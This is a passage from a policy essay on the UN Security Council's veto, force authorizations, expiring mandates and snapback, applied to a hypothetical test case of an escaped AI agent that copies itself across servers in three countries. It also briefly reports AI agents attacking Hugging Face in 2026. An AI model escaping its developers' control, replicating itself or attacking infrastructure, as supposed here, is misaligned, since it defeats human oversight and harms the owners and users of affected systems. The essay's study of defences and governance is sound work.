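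Vetoes became much rarer after the Cold War. In the 1990s they defeated ten proposals, the fewest of any decade, including the private vote of 1996. Permanent members cast 36 vetoes in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 47 in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. In 2024 they defeated seven drafts, the most since 1986.

The civil war in Syria, which had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015, accounts for much of the increase. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, ten of them together with China. The first, in October 2011, would have condemned the Syrian government's violence against protesters, and it had exactly the nine votes it needed. In May 2014 thirteen members voted to refer the war to the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed the referral. Later drafts concerned ceasefires, chemical weapons and aid deliveries, and some of those vetoes ended existing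 UN operations.

The Hormuz veto of 7 April 2026 matters more for AI stabilization because the proposed measures were defensive. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, was largely closed to trade. Bahrain and five other Arab states drafted a resolution demanding that Iran stop attacking ships and encouraging interested countries to coordinate their protection of shipping, including by escorting merchant vessels. According to UN News' *Security Council*, eleven members voted in favour, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia voted against.

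Both vetoing states objected to the draft's account of the war. Russia's ambassador complained that it presented Iran as the only source of tension and did not mention the American and Israeli attacks. His Chinese colleague said it missed the root causes. Sponsors of an AI resolution could face the same kind of objection if they blamed a country for an escaped agent, even if they wanted only permission to block the agent. A majority may also be asking for very little. The Hormuz draft did not order anyone to escort ships, and its eleven supporters could still coordinate their escorts without a resolution.

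In September Russia and China cast another joint veto, against an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The vote was again eleven to two, with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The sanctions themselves stayed in force, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In October Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara.

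### Vetoes that nobody casts

These totals leave out the pocket veto, a threatened veto that keeps a draft from coming to a vote. A sponsor who learns that a permanent member will vote no may drop the draft, or weaken it until that member stops objecting. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where an open or implied threat kept the Council from taking meaningful action on atrocities.

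Researchers cannot easily count these cases. The Council normally circulates a draft as an official document only when its sponsors expect it to pass, so most abandoned drafts leave no public record. A threat may also be only a hint in a private conversation, which the two sides later remember differently. Security Council Report suggests that an independent institute keep a register of who made each threat, how, and against what text. The institute would depend on accounts from diplomats, who would have reasons to slant them.

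The choice of a Secretary-General offers a rare view of the process. The Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and the veto applies to that recommendation, so members first hold informal polls to learn which candidates the permanent members would block. On 30 November 2026, two permanent members again opposed the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, and one opposed Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, according to unnamed sources in The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026). These objections held up both candidates but will not appear in the tables of vetoes.

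Changes in the number of vetoes are therefore hard to interpret. The number rises when permanent members object more often, but also when sponsors stop withdrawing drafts that are going to fail. Sievers and Daws attribute part of the increase in divided votes since 2000 to members being less willing to hide their disagreements. Russia has complained that its opponents sometimes force votes to make Russia look bad. Vetoes were rare in the 1990s, but the permanent members still disagreed. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without asking the Council for authorization, because its members expected a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one.

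### Is the veto worth its cost?

One argument for the veto is that it keeps the great powers in the UN. Japan, Germany and Italy left the League of Nations in the 1930s, and the League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland. No permanent member has left the UN. The veto is probably part of the explanation, since a government has less reason to leave an organization that cannot order it to do anything serious. It can't be the only reason, because a permanent member that left would also lose its influence over everyone else.

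The veto also stops the Council from going to war with a great power. On 30 October 1956, Britain and France vetoed two drafts on the Suez crisis as they prepared to send troops to Egypt. Five days later, the Soviet Union vetoed a draft on its own invasion of Hungary. If a majority vote had been enough to authorize force, the Council might have asked its members to fight a nuclear-armed state. It's hard to see which members would have obeyed, or how doing so would have made anyone safer.

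But few recent vetoes fit this description. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) lists 61 drafts and amendments that permanent members vetoed from 2000 to the end of 2025. Seven concerned Russia's conflicts with Georgia and Ukraine, and 39 concerned Syria or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, where the vetoing states were mostly protecting a partner. Defenders of the veto can reply that great powers also go to war over their partners, and that by late 2015 both Russian and American forces were operating in Syria. This is a fair point about drafts that would have authorized force there, but it does much less to justify blocking a condemnation or a call for a ceasefire.

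Critics of the veto mainly object that it paralyses the Council. When the Council cannot act, people it might have protected die, and the governments responsible learn that an ally with a veto protects them better than good behaviour does. Security Council Report adds that repeated vetoes damage the Council's standing, so governments take it less seriously even when its members do agree.

This criticism is strong, but it can be overstated. A veto causes inaction only if at least nine members want to act and someone is ready to carry out the decision. In 1994 few governments were willing to send troops to Rwanda, whatever the voting rule. Many of the vetoed drafts on Syria contained no means of enforcement, so the war might well have continued if they had passed.

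Russia also defends the veto as a way to force members to compromise. It can do so, but the bargaining favours the member most willing to go without an agreement. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a draft on sending aid across Syria's borders, and the Council agreed on a different text four days later. Denmark gave part of the credit to pressure from the ten elected members. The new text ran for six months, as Russia had wanted, rather than the year that thirteen members had voted for.

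On balance, the veto is easiest to defend when the proposed enforcement is against a permanent member, because overriding that member's veto could start a major war. The case for it is much weaker when the target is a third country, and weaker still when the draft resolution contains no enforcement measures. Article 27(3) makes none of these distinctions, so critics have tried to persuade the permanent members to observe them voluntarily.

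### Attempts at restraint

Most efforts to limit use of the veto concern mass atrocities. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members not veto military intervention to protect civilians if it had majority support and the members' own vital interests were not at stake. In 2005 world leaders endorsed a responsibility to protect populations but left out any call to restrain use of the veto, reportedly because China, Russia and the United States objected.

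Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015, which Security Council Report describes in detail.

- France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. By March 2026, 107 states supported the proposal, but France was the only permanent member among them.
- A group of small and medium-sized states wrote a code of conduct, under which any state on the Council, permanent or elected, promises not to vote against a "credible" draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. It had 130 member states behind it by the same date, including France and Britain. The word "credible" was Britain's condition for joining.

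France and Britain had not cast a veto in about 25 years when they made these promises, so they gave up little. The United States, Russia and China, which do use the veto, have supported neither pledge.

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein and others proposed it, and the United States, France and Britain co-sponsored it. The resolution requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on it. The vetoing state may speak first. It doesn't have to explain itself, though by March 2026 every vetoing state had chosen to speak.

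The General Assembly can debate a veto but cannot overturn it. At the meeting on the Iran panel on 1 October 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China blamed the dispute on America's withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. On 10 November the Assembly debated Russia's veto on Western Sahara. France's ambassador said that the veto must be used with restraint and discernment, according to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026). Russia answered that the American draft had marginalized the independence movement, according to Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026).

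The debates give other governments an explanation they can quote and dispute, but they have not visibly reduced the number of vetoes. Permanent members vetoed 20 drafts and amendments between the adoption of resolution 76/262 and the end of 2025, and at least three more drafts in 2026. When the Council is deadlocked, the Assembly can also make its own recommendations under a procedure called Uniting for Peace, but they are not binding.

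Only an amendment to the Charter could remove the veto or narrow it in law. Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members (currently 129 of 193) to ratify it. The ratifying states must include all five permanent members, so any one of them can block a change to the veto.

The UN Charter can be amended. In 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, although France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. All four had ratified the change by 1965. But enlargement left the veto untouched, and no permanent member has since shown any sign of giving it up. Anyone who wants an AI institution with no veto, or a narrower one, would do better to write that into the founding agreement, because states that receive a veto at the start will probably keep it.

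### The vote in the test case

Suppose the defender's supporters draft a resolution that names the escaped agent as the threat and lets the defender enter servers in all three countries. With good evidence they could probably get nine votes, but one of the three countries is a permanent member and could still veto the resolution.

In the simple model, if each of the other four permanent members has a 90% chance of going along, there is a 66% chance that all four do. If the host is as willing as the others, the chance that all five go along is 59%. If the host would accept foreign operators on its servers only one time in five, that chance is 13%. The ally's patron may also be reluctant, which would lower the odds further.

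The obvious way for the sponsors to avoid a veto is to remove the permanent member's territory from the draft, and then perhaps the ally's. Each cut makes the draft easier to pass but less useful, because the omitted countries would still hold copies. A resolution covering only the unprotected state would be the easiest to pass. The sponsors would probably make these cuts in private, after hearing from the permanent member's ambassador. The Council might then adopt the remaining text unanimously, which would appear in the official record as a success.

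A more promising draft would aim for the host's abstention. It could require every government to remove the copies from its own territory by a deadline, and authorize outside operators to enter only if a government failed to remove them and the Council agreed in a second vote. The permanent member could veto outside operators' entry in that second vote, so it would have less reason to block the first resolution. However, other countries would largely have to take the permanent member's word that its servers were clean.

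The existing restraints would do little to dissuade a host from using its veto. The pledges cover genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and an agent that copies itself and rents servers commits none of these. The duty to abstain would not help much either, even if the Council only recommended peaceful steps under Chapter VI. The host could argue that a program nobody commands creates a situation rather than a dispute, and that the host is not a party to any dispute. Resolution 76/262 would give other governments a chance to criticize a veto in public, but that debate could come up to ten working days later. That is two weeks, longer than the nine days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were the likely source.

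The host could not stop the Council from discussing the agent, because no veto applies to procedural decisions. Nine members could put the agent on the agenda and invite specialists to present the evidence. The Council could do this within a day or two, before any government had committed itself to a vote, and the host would then have to refuse in front of everyone who had heard the evidence.

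## Authorizing force without owning any

The Security Council has no forces of its own, so in practice it authorizes force and relies on governments to carry out its resolutions. The Charter's drafters had planned a stronger arrangement.

### The force the Charter planned

The plan grew out of proposals in the 1930s and 1940s for an international air force. Supporters hoped to take a frightening new technology out of national control and use it to keep the peace, as Chesterman recounts in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), an essay on AI and international law. Enthusiasm had faded by the time the great powers met at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 to outline the UN. The Soviet delegation still raised the idea, but the delegates settled on national units that the Council could summon.

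Under Article 43 of the Charter, all UN members promise to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Council, including rights of passage. The promise takes effect through special agreements that set the number, type, readiness and location of the forces. The Council is supposed to negotiate these agreements "as soon as possible". Under Article 45, members must also keep air units immediately available for urgent action. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would give the forces strategic direction. The Charter left open who would command them, to be decided later.

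In February 1946 the Council asked the committee to work out the details. The committee produced 41 draft articles in April 1947 and agreed on 25 of them. The members disagreed most over what each permanent member should contribute. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of the negotiations, prints the rival texts. The Soviet Union wanted the five to provide forces of equal strength and composition. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mostly ships and another mostly troops. The Soviet Union objected that this would give some states an advantage. It also wanted the forces to stay on their own countries' territory between missions, because it feared that foreign bases would help its rivals encircle it.

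The Council discussed the drafts in June and July 1947, failed to agree on contributions, and never returned to them. No government has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

The Cold War is the usual explanation for why the Article 43 agreements were never concluded. *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024) also mentions that governments did not want to surrender control of their forces. Later events fit this second explanation better. In the early 1990s, Russia supported negotiating the agreements and the Secretary-General recommended it, but the United States and Britain did not publicly back the idea, and no agreements were concluded. The Military Staff Committee still exists and met 33 times in 2023, mostly to review peacekeeping missions, but it has never directed any forces.

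Even the 1947 plan would have left the Council with borrowed forces. Under articles the Council provisionally adopted, each contingent would have kept a commander appointed by its own government, who could consult that government on any matter.

### Permission instead of an army

The Council instead authorizes willing states to use "all necessary means" (or "measures"), a phrase that diplomats understand to include armed force. The states supply the forces, pay for them and choose the commanders. Article 48 of the Charter supports this practice because it lets the Council have some members act on behalf of all. Levin counts only three full peace-enforcement operations of this kind. The count is narrow, since it omits cases such as Haiti in 1994, where the Council also authorized force, but the three make a useful comparison.

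| | Korea | Kuwait | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 25 June 1950 | 2 August 1990 | 15 February 2011 |
| Authorization of force | 27 June 1950 (resolution 83) | 29 November 1990 (resolution 678) | 17 March 2011 (resolution 1973) |
| Days between them | 2 | 119 | 30 |
| Vote | 7 to 1, with two members not voting and the Soviet Union absent | 12 to 2, with China abstaining | 10 to 0, with five abstentions |
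| Command | An American general, under the UN flag | American and Saudi generals | The United States and its partners, then NATO |
| Reports | From the United States, "as appropriate" | From the states involved, "regularly" | From the states involved, immediately, and from the Secretary-General, monthly |

The Council acted quickly on Korea partly because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings over who should represent China. It recommended helping South Korea repel the North's attack and "restore international peace and security in the area". On 7 July it asked the United States to name a commander, and President Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur.

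That autumn MacArthur's forces drove the North Koreans back across the old border and kept going, to try to unify the country. Supporters of the advance could cite the broad phrase about restoring peace and a General Assembly resolution of October 1950. China then entered the war, which lasted until 1953 and ended roughly where it had begun. The Soviet ambassador had returned to the Council by August 1950 and could veto any new instructions, but Truman did not need the Council's approval to dismiss MacArthur in April 1951.

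After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council tried sanctions first. In resolution 678 it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw and authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use force after that date. Levin notes that the United States opposed putting the coalition under the Military Staff Committee. The coalition bombed targets across Iraq, freed Kuwait by the end of February and did not go on to Baghdad. Of the three operations, this one stayed closest to its stated purpose. But in 2003 the United States and Britain cited the same resolution as part of their legal case for invading Iraq, over the objections of other Council members.

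The sharpest dispute about wording was over Libya. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached Benghazi, the main rebel city, the Council authorized states to protect civilians and enforce a no-fly zone, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Two days later French, British and American forces attacked. NATO had taken over the whole operation by the end of the month. Its aircraft struck command centres and troops far from Benghazi, while France sent weapons to rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. In October a NATO strike hit his convoy, and rebels captured him and held him until he died.

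Russia and China accused NATO of turning the protection of civilians into regime change, as did South Africa, which had voted for the resolution. The African Union had meanwhile been trying to arrange a ceasefire that might have left Gaddafi in power. NATO replied that it attacked only military targets, that the command centres it hit were directing attacks on civilians, and that civilians would remain in danger as long as Gaddafi's forces kept fighting.

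This reply has some merit, since the Council had set no test for when civilians would be safe. But under NATO's reading, the permission lasted until one side won the war, which was more than the abstaining members thought they were allowing. In 2016 the British parliament's foreign affairs committee concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change.

The dispute also made later resolutions harder to pass. Russia cited Libya in October 2011 when it cast its first veto on Syria. Russia had its own reasons to protect the Syrian government, but NATO's actions in Libya had given it an argument that other states took seriously.

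### Gaza and the Board of Peace

The Council delegated even more in November 2025. Under its *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, a Board of Peace acts as Gaza's transitional administration. The Board and cooperating states may create an International Stabilization Force, under a unified command acceptable to the Board, and use "all necessary measures". The Board's tasks include reconstruction, public services, movement in and out of Gaza, and anything else needed to carry out an American peace plan. That plan, annexed to the resolution, makes President Donald Trump the Board's chair.

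In return, the Council requested a written report every six months and set an end date of 31 December 2027. Southey (2025), in *The Security Council as Architect*, doubts that this is enough, citing the principle that the Council must keep appropriate oversight of any powers it hands to outside bodies. The UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor answered to the Secretary-General and the Council, but the Board of Peace is not a UN body, and the Council set no criteria for choosing its members. Southey describes the force as authorized under Chapter VII, but the resolution never mentions Chapter VII.

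Thirteen members voted for the resolution, and China and Russia abstained. China called the text "vague and unclear" about the structure and membership of the Board and the force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025). Several members who voted in favour had similar complaints but feared that the ceasefire would collapse. Panama's ambassador said that "the perfect is the enemy of the good". Urgency therefore helped produce a broad mandate, as it probably would in an AI emergency.

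Even so, the Council's permission did not put a force in Gaza. A year later the Board told the Council that missing Israeli approvals had delayed deployment, according to Boston 25 News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza* (2026). Israel signed an agreement allowing the force to deploy on 29 November 2026, as Arab News reports in *Collapse of Gaza ceasefire would leave no peace plan to return to*. By then Morocco, Kosovo and Albania had agreed with the Board to take part, according to JNS's *Board of Peace briefs Trump on latest Gaza developments* (2026).

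### Licensing services that others own

If the Council authorized AI stabilization, it would probably have to license AI services that a few states and companies own and operate. The owners could decline to take part, as governments can when the Council asks for troops.

Companies make this harder. Chesterman notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford University tracked, and that the UN is poorly suited to giving private companies a direct role. The Council would therefore most likely license a government, which would then order or pay a company to do the work. This adds another step between the Council's vote and the people who carry it out. The company's engineers might also refuse, or the company might want protection from lawsuits first.

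A shared pool of defensive services would revive the 1947 argument over whether the permanent members should contribute equally. Suppose, for illustration, that the five could contribute 50, 40, 4, 3 and 3 units of defensive capacity. Under the Soviet principle of equality, each would give 3, for a total of 15. If each gave all it could, the total would be 100, but two countries would supply 90. The real imbalance may be smaller, but a pool strong enough to stop a capable agent would still depend heavily on whichever members were ahead in AI, and the others would rely on services they could not match or easily inspect.

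The owner would also have more control over an AI service than a government has over troops abroad. It could change the software overnight, or switch it off, and other countries might not notice. The Council could reduce this risk by licensing only a version that experts from several countries had tested, and by requiring a new test after every change. But these tests would delay repairs when attackers found a weakness.

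Libya also suggests how an AI operation could go beyond its authorized purpose. The aircraft that protected Benghazi were equally useful for helping the rebels win. AI services that search a country's servers for a dangerous agent could also copy its government's secrets, and an intelligence agency would be tempted to let them. A licence to use "all necessary means" against the agent would let the operator decide what was necessary.

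AI services do have one advantage over armies, which is that their operators can record every action automatically. In Korea, Kuwait and Libya, Council members learned about the operations mostly from the states running them. With AI services, the Council would not have to rely on a commander's summary, because it could require operators to send their records directly to inspectors, in a form the operators could not alter afterwards.

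### Days against hours

The Council can meet within hours, since Article 28 requires every member to keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Decisions take longer because diplomats need instructions from their governments and sponsors need votes. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council condemned the invasion and demanded withdrawal, but it took another 119 days to authorize force. Even in Korea, where authorization took two days, Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to help South Korea before the Council voted.

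Software can spread much faster. In January 2003, Slammer, a worm that copied itself between servers, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were slower, but they averaged one action every 25 seconds over five days. At that rate, they would have taken about 7,000 actions in the time the Council needed for Korea.

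An agent that doubled its copies every six hours would go from one copy to 256 in two days, though it would run out of reachable servers before the 30 days that the Council took to authorize force in Libya. A vote within six hours would leave only two copies to remove. Fifteen governments will not reliably draft a resolution that quickly, and even six hours would be too slow against something like the Slammer worm.

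### Permission in advance

The obvious remedy is to authorize the defence before an attack. The forces planned in 1947 were to be ready in advance and able to act early enough to forestall a breach of the peace, but the Council would still decide each time whether to use them. Under a standing authorization for automated defence, the Council would make that decision in advance too, and an operator could act as soon as certain conditions held.

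Bosnia shows that force authorized in advance can still come too late if each use needs further approvals. In 1993 the Council authorized air power to support UN peacekeepers around several "safe areas", including the town of Srebrenica. UN and NATO officials both had to approve each use, an arrangement known as the dual key. When Bosnian Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica in July 1995, Dutch peacekeepers repeatedly asked for air support. Aircraft dropped two bombs on the afternoon of 11 July, and the town fell the same day. The attackers then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Later that month the Secretary-General gave the UN's power of approval to a military commander, and large-scale air strikes began at the end of August.

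A standing authorization for AI would need more precise terms than any of these resolutions. It would have to specify at least four things.

1. Triggers. The Council would have to define the evidence that allows an operator to act, such as proof that a program is copying itself across borders without its owner's consent.
2. Permitted acts. It would have to say what operators may do to a machine, and which machines they may never touch.
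3. Reporting. It would have to say who receives the records, how quickly, and who can order a stop.
4. Liability. It would have to decide who pays when the defence harms someone by mistake.

Setting the trigger is hard because dangerous agents would be rare among ordinary customers. Suppose server companies have 10 million customer accounts, of which 100 are running copies of an agent, and a test catches 99% of the copies and wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. It would find 99 copies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 99% of the alarms would be wrong. Adding a second, equally accurate test would cut the false alarms to about 10 but miss one more copy, provided the two tests made their mistakes independently. Tests built by the same company or trained on the same data would probably make some of the same mistakes.

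The authorization should therefore require confirmation from at least two separately built systems. Attackers could also plan around published triggers, as the drafters at San Francisco feared they would if the Charter listed acts of aggression. Keeping the technical details secret would make this harder, but governments would then be voting for a rule they could not read.

False alarms matter less if operators can undo their actions. The Council could let them suspend a machine or cut its network connection immediately, but require a separate decision before they delete anything. Even an hour's suspension of a hospital's systems could kill a patient, so the Council would need to exclude some machines or require a person to approve each action against them. The Council could also ban operators from reading customers' data beyond what the test requires, much as it ruled out an occupation force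 in Libya.

Reports would have to arrive much faster than in the past. A six-month interval may be tolerable for rebuilding Gaza, but an automated defence could suspend thousands of machines in a morning. Inspectors would need the records within minutes and the authority to order a pause while they checked them. Interpreting the records would also take more computing power and expertise than any UN body now has.

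Past resolutions offer little guidance on liability. A UN inquiry found that five NATO strikes in Libya killed 60 civilians, but the Council had not mentioned compensation in resolution 1973. After the Gulf War, the Council made Iraq pay compensation, and a UN commission had distributed about $52 billion from Iraqi oil revenue by 2022. An escaped AI agent has no comparable source of money, and its developer may be unknown or bankrupt. Operators and their governments would probably have to pay into a fund in advance, which would also give them a reason to keep false alarms low.

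### What the Council would give up

A permanent member that accepts a standing authorization gives up its veto over each later operation. When it votes, it doesn't know which agent the defence will attack or whose servers the defence will enter. The Council also gives up its chance to question the evidence before each operation, because the operator, or the operator's software, decides whether the trigger conditions hold. Unless the authorization has an end date, a single permanent member can veto its repeal.

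Supporters can answer that the Council already has very little control once an operation begins. Members could not redirect MacArthur, and the states that objected to NATO's campaign in Libya could not stop it. A detailed authorization with automatic records might give Council members more control than a resolution hurried through during a crisis. This argument is persuasive for reversible acts such as suspending a machine, where delay can be worse than a mistake, but much less so for deleting data or damaging equipment, because later review cannot restore what an operator destroyed.

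Advance authorization would not solve the problem of ownership either. Someone has to build the services, maintain them and keep them ready for an attack that may never come. The Council could invite governments to do this under Article 43, which covers "assistance" and "facilities" as well as armed forces. Levin points out that the Council could probably open negotiations by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Each government would still have to sign and ratify its own agreement. None has done so in the eighty years since the Charter was adopted, so few are likely to do so quickly.

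### Operators in the test case

Without a standing authorization, the defender in the test case would have to wait for a vote while the agent copied itself. If the Council took two days, as it did over Korea, and the copies doubled every six hours, each copy running when the debate began could have become 256. Once authorized, the defender would choose its own commanders and write its own reports, unless the sponsors had negotiated stricter terms in time.

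With a standing authorization, the defender's services could suspend the infected machines in all three countries once two independent tests had confirmed the agent. But the permanent member would have to agree to this beforehand, and it would almost certainly refuse to give a foreign company automatic access to its servers. It might agree to run the approved services on its own territory, under its own commander, and share the records with inspectors. The drafters of 1947 made a similar concession when they left each contingent under national command.

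The permanent member's ally could ask its patron to operate the services, or build its own if it had the means. The unprotected state would probably have to accept a foreign operator, most likely an American or Chinese one. Its government could reasonably fear that the operator would look at more than the agent. The limits on reading data would therefore matter most to this state, which would also have the least power to enforce them.

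Suspending the machines would stop the agent from spreading, but frozen copies would remain in three countries. Inspectors would need some of them as evidence to check that the defence had been justified and to settle claims from customers whose work had stopped. Meanwhile, each host would hold a copy it could study or restart. The Council would still have to decide when to delete the copies, but this time it could take a few days.

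## Ending or renewing a mandate

The voting rule that makes it hard to start a defence against AI agents also makes it hard to change or stop one. Any change needs nine votes and no veto, so a government that prefers the default (what happens if the Council does nothing) needs only one permanent member willing to veto the change. The default therefore determines who holds power over an existing mandate.

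In the simple model used earlier, where every member votes yes or no at random, a draft resolution passes 2.6% of the time. An open-ended mandate would therefore survive a vote to end it 97.4% of the time, while a mandate that lapses unless the Council renews it would survive only 2.6% of the time.

### Mandates with no end date

If the Security Council adopts a measure without an end date, it can end the measure only through a new decision, which any permanent member can veto. David Caron, an American international lawyer, called this the reverse veto in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). It lets one permanent member keep a measure in force even if the other fourteen Council members want to end it. Caron suggested that the resolution starting a measure include an easier voting rule for ending it.

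The problem had seldom come up before the 1990s. As Security Council Report notes, the Council imposed only two sanctions regimes during the Cold War, on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. In August 1990, it banned almost all trade with Iraq to force it out of Kuwait. It kept the ban after the war, but decided in April 1991 that countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. That agreement required a vote, which any permanent member could veto.

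By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo on Iraq. US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in March 1997 that her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Nobody put a draft resolution lifting the embargo to a vote, so the United States never had to veto one. The Council lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown the Iraqi government.

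The American position had some basis, since Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. But American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Ordinary Iraqis lived under the embargo for more than a decade partly because their government could not or would not prove that the weapons were gone.

A reverse veto keeps a measure legally in force, but it can't make governments comply. In June 1998 African leaders announced that their countries would stop observing the Council's flight ban on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial of the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. The two governments proposed such a trial in the Netherlands that August.

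The default can also help a different side from the one that wanted it. In June 1999, after NATO's war over Kosovo, the Council set up a UN administration there and authorized a NATO-led force. Both would last twelve months and then continue "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". This wording spared NATO a possible Russian veto every year. But Russia rejects Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence, and the same wording now lets it veto any attempt to end the UN's formal role there.

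### Mandates that expire

Starting around 2000, the Council gave many new sanctions an end date, often a year away. An end date shifts the advantage to whoever wants the mandate to end. Russia used that advantage three times between July 2023 and March 2024, over Syria, Mali and North Korea. Each time, thirteen members voted to renew, Russia voted against and China abstained.

From 2014, the Council let UN convoys bring aid into opposition-held parts of Syria without the government's consent. Over successive renewals, Russia got the permission cut from four border crossings to one and from a year to six months (The National, 2023). In July 2023, Brazil and Switzerland wanted another year and offered nine months as a compromise, but Russia insisted on six. Russia vetoed their draft on 11 July, a day after the permission expired.

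The American ambassador said the operation had been helping 2.7 million people a month, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*. Syria soon offered its own consent for six months, and convoys resumed at the crossing in September. By then, people in the area had gone about ten weeks without UN deliveries through it, and the UN had lost its right to use the crossing without the Syrian government's agreement.

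Russia's veto on 30 August 2023 ended the Security Council's sanctions against eight people suspected of sabotaging a peace agreement in Mali, along with the work of the panel of experts monitoring the country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russian Veto Puts Rights in Mali at Risk* (2023). That month the panel had accused Malian troops and their foreign partners of grave abuses. VOA reports that the partners were believed to be the Russian mercenary group Wagner.

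Russia argued that the Council had created the sanctions at Mali's request and that Mali now wanted them lifted. The Council's three African members considered that request and still voted to renew. Russia then proposed keeping the sanctions for one final year but immediately closing the panel that monitored them, according to the United Nations' *Veto by Russian Federation Results in Security Council's Failure* (2023). This proposal undermines Russia's explanation, because if Mali's wishes had been the main concern, Russia would have had little reason to offer another year of sanctions and end only the monitoring.

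The panel on North Korea, created in 2009, had eight experts who helped the Council's sanctions committee assess whether countries were complying. Russia's veto on 28 March 2024 ended the panel's mandate, but the sanctions stayed in force, as the Associated Press (2024) reported. The sanctions had no end date, so Russia could not remove them without American, British and French agreement. It could end the panel alone because the panel's mandate needed renewal every year. Russia had also asked for the sanctions to require annual renewal, which would have let it end them the same way.

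The experts had been investigating North Korean arms supplies to Russia. Shortly before their mandate ran out, they determined that debris from a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv was from a North Korean missile. The United States and ten other countries announced their own monitoring team that October, but it does not report on the Council's behalf.

The other members could have preserved part of the mandates in Syria and Mali by accepting Russia's terms. But Russia's six-month draft on Syria got only two votes, and its draft on Mali got only Russia's own vote. France objected that six months would leave Syrians facing uncertainty in winter. Another reason to refuse was that a concession made to save a mandate one year becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. The number of Syrian crossings had already shrunk in this way.

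### How snapback works

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, combined features of both designs. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the limits, without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. The deal therefore included snapback, a rule under which suspended sanctions return automatically unless the Council votes to keep them suspended.

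The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) prints the procedure.

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant. No court or inspector has to confirm this.
2. Any Council member then has ten days to submit a draft that would keep the sanctions off. If nobody does, the Council's president must submit one.
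3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the complaint. It needs the usual nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop the process before then by reporting that the problem has been resolved.

Snapback keeps the Charter's voting rule but has the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief, instead of whether to reimpose sanctions. Any permanent member can therefore bring sanctions back by vetoing the relief, and the others cannot veto their return. The Council used a similar method for nuclear-related trade with Iran. A commission of participants in the nuclear deal reviewed proposed sales, and its recommendations took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

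The resolution's provisions were also due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted. The Council would then close its file on Iran's nuclear programme, unless the old sanctions had returned first. Anyone who wanted to use snapback therefore had to complain at least thirty days before that date.

The United States tried to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal. It argued that it still had the right to do so because Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant in the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council's president took no action. The attempt showed that an automatic procedure still needs someone to decide whether a complaint is valid.

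### The Iran sanctions return

France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, complained on 28 August 2025. South Korea, as the Council's president, submitted the required draft, and the Council voted on 19 September. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted to keep the sanctions off. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to Mishra (2025).

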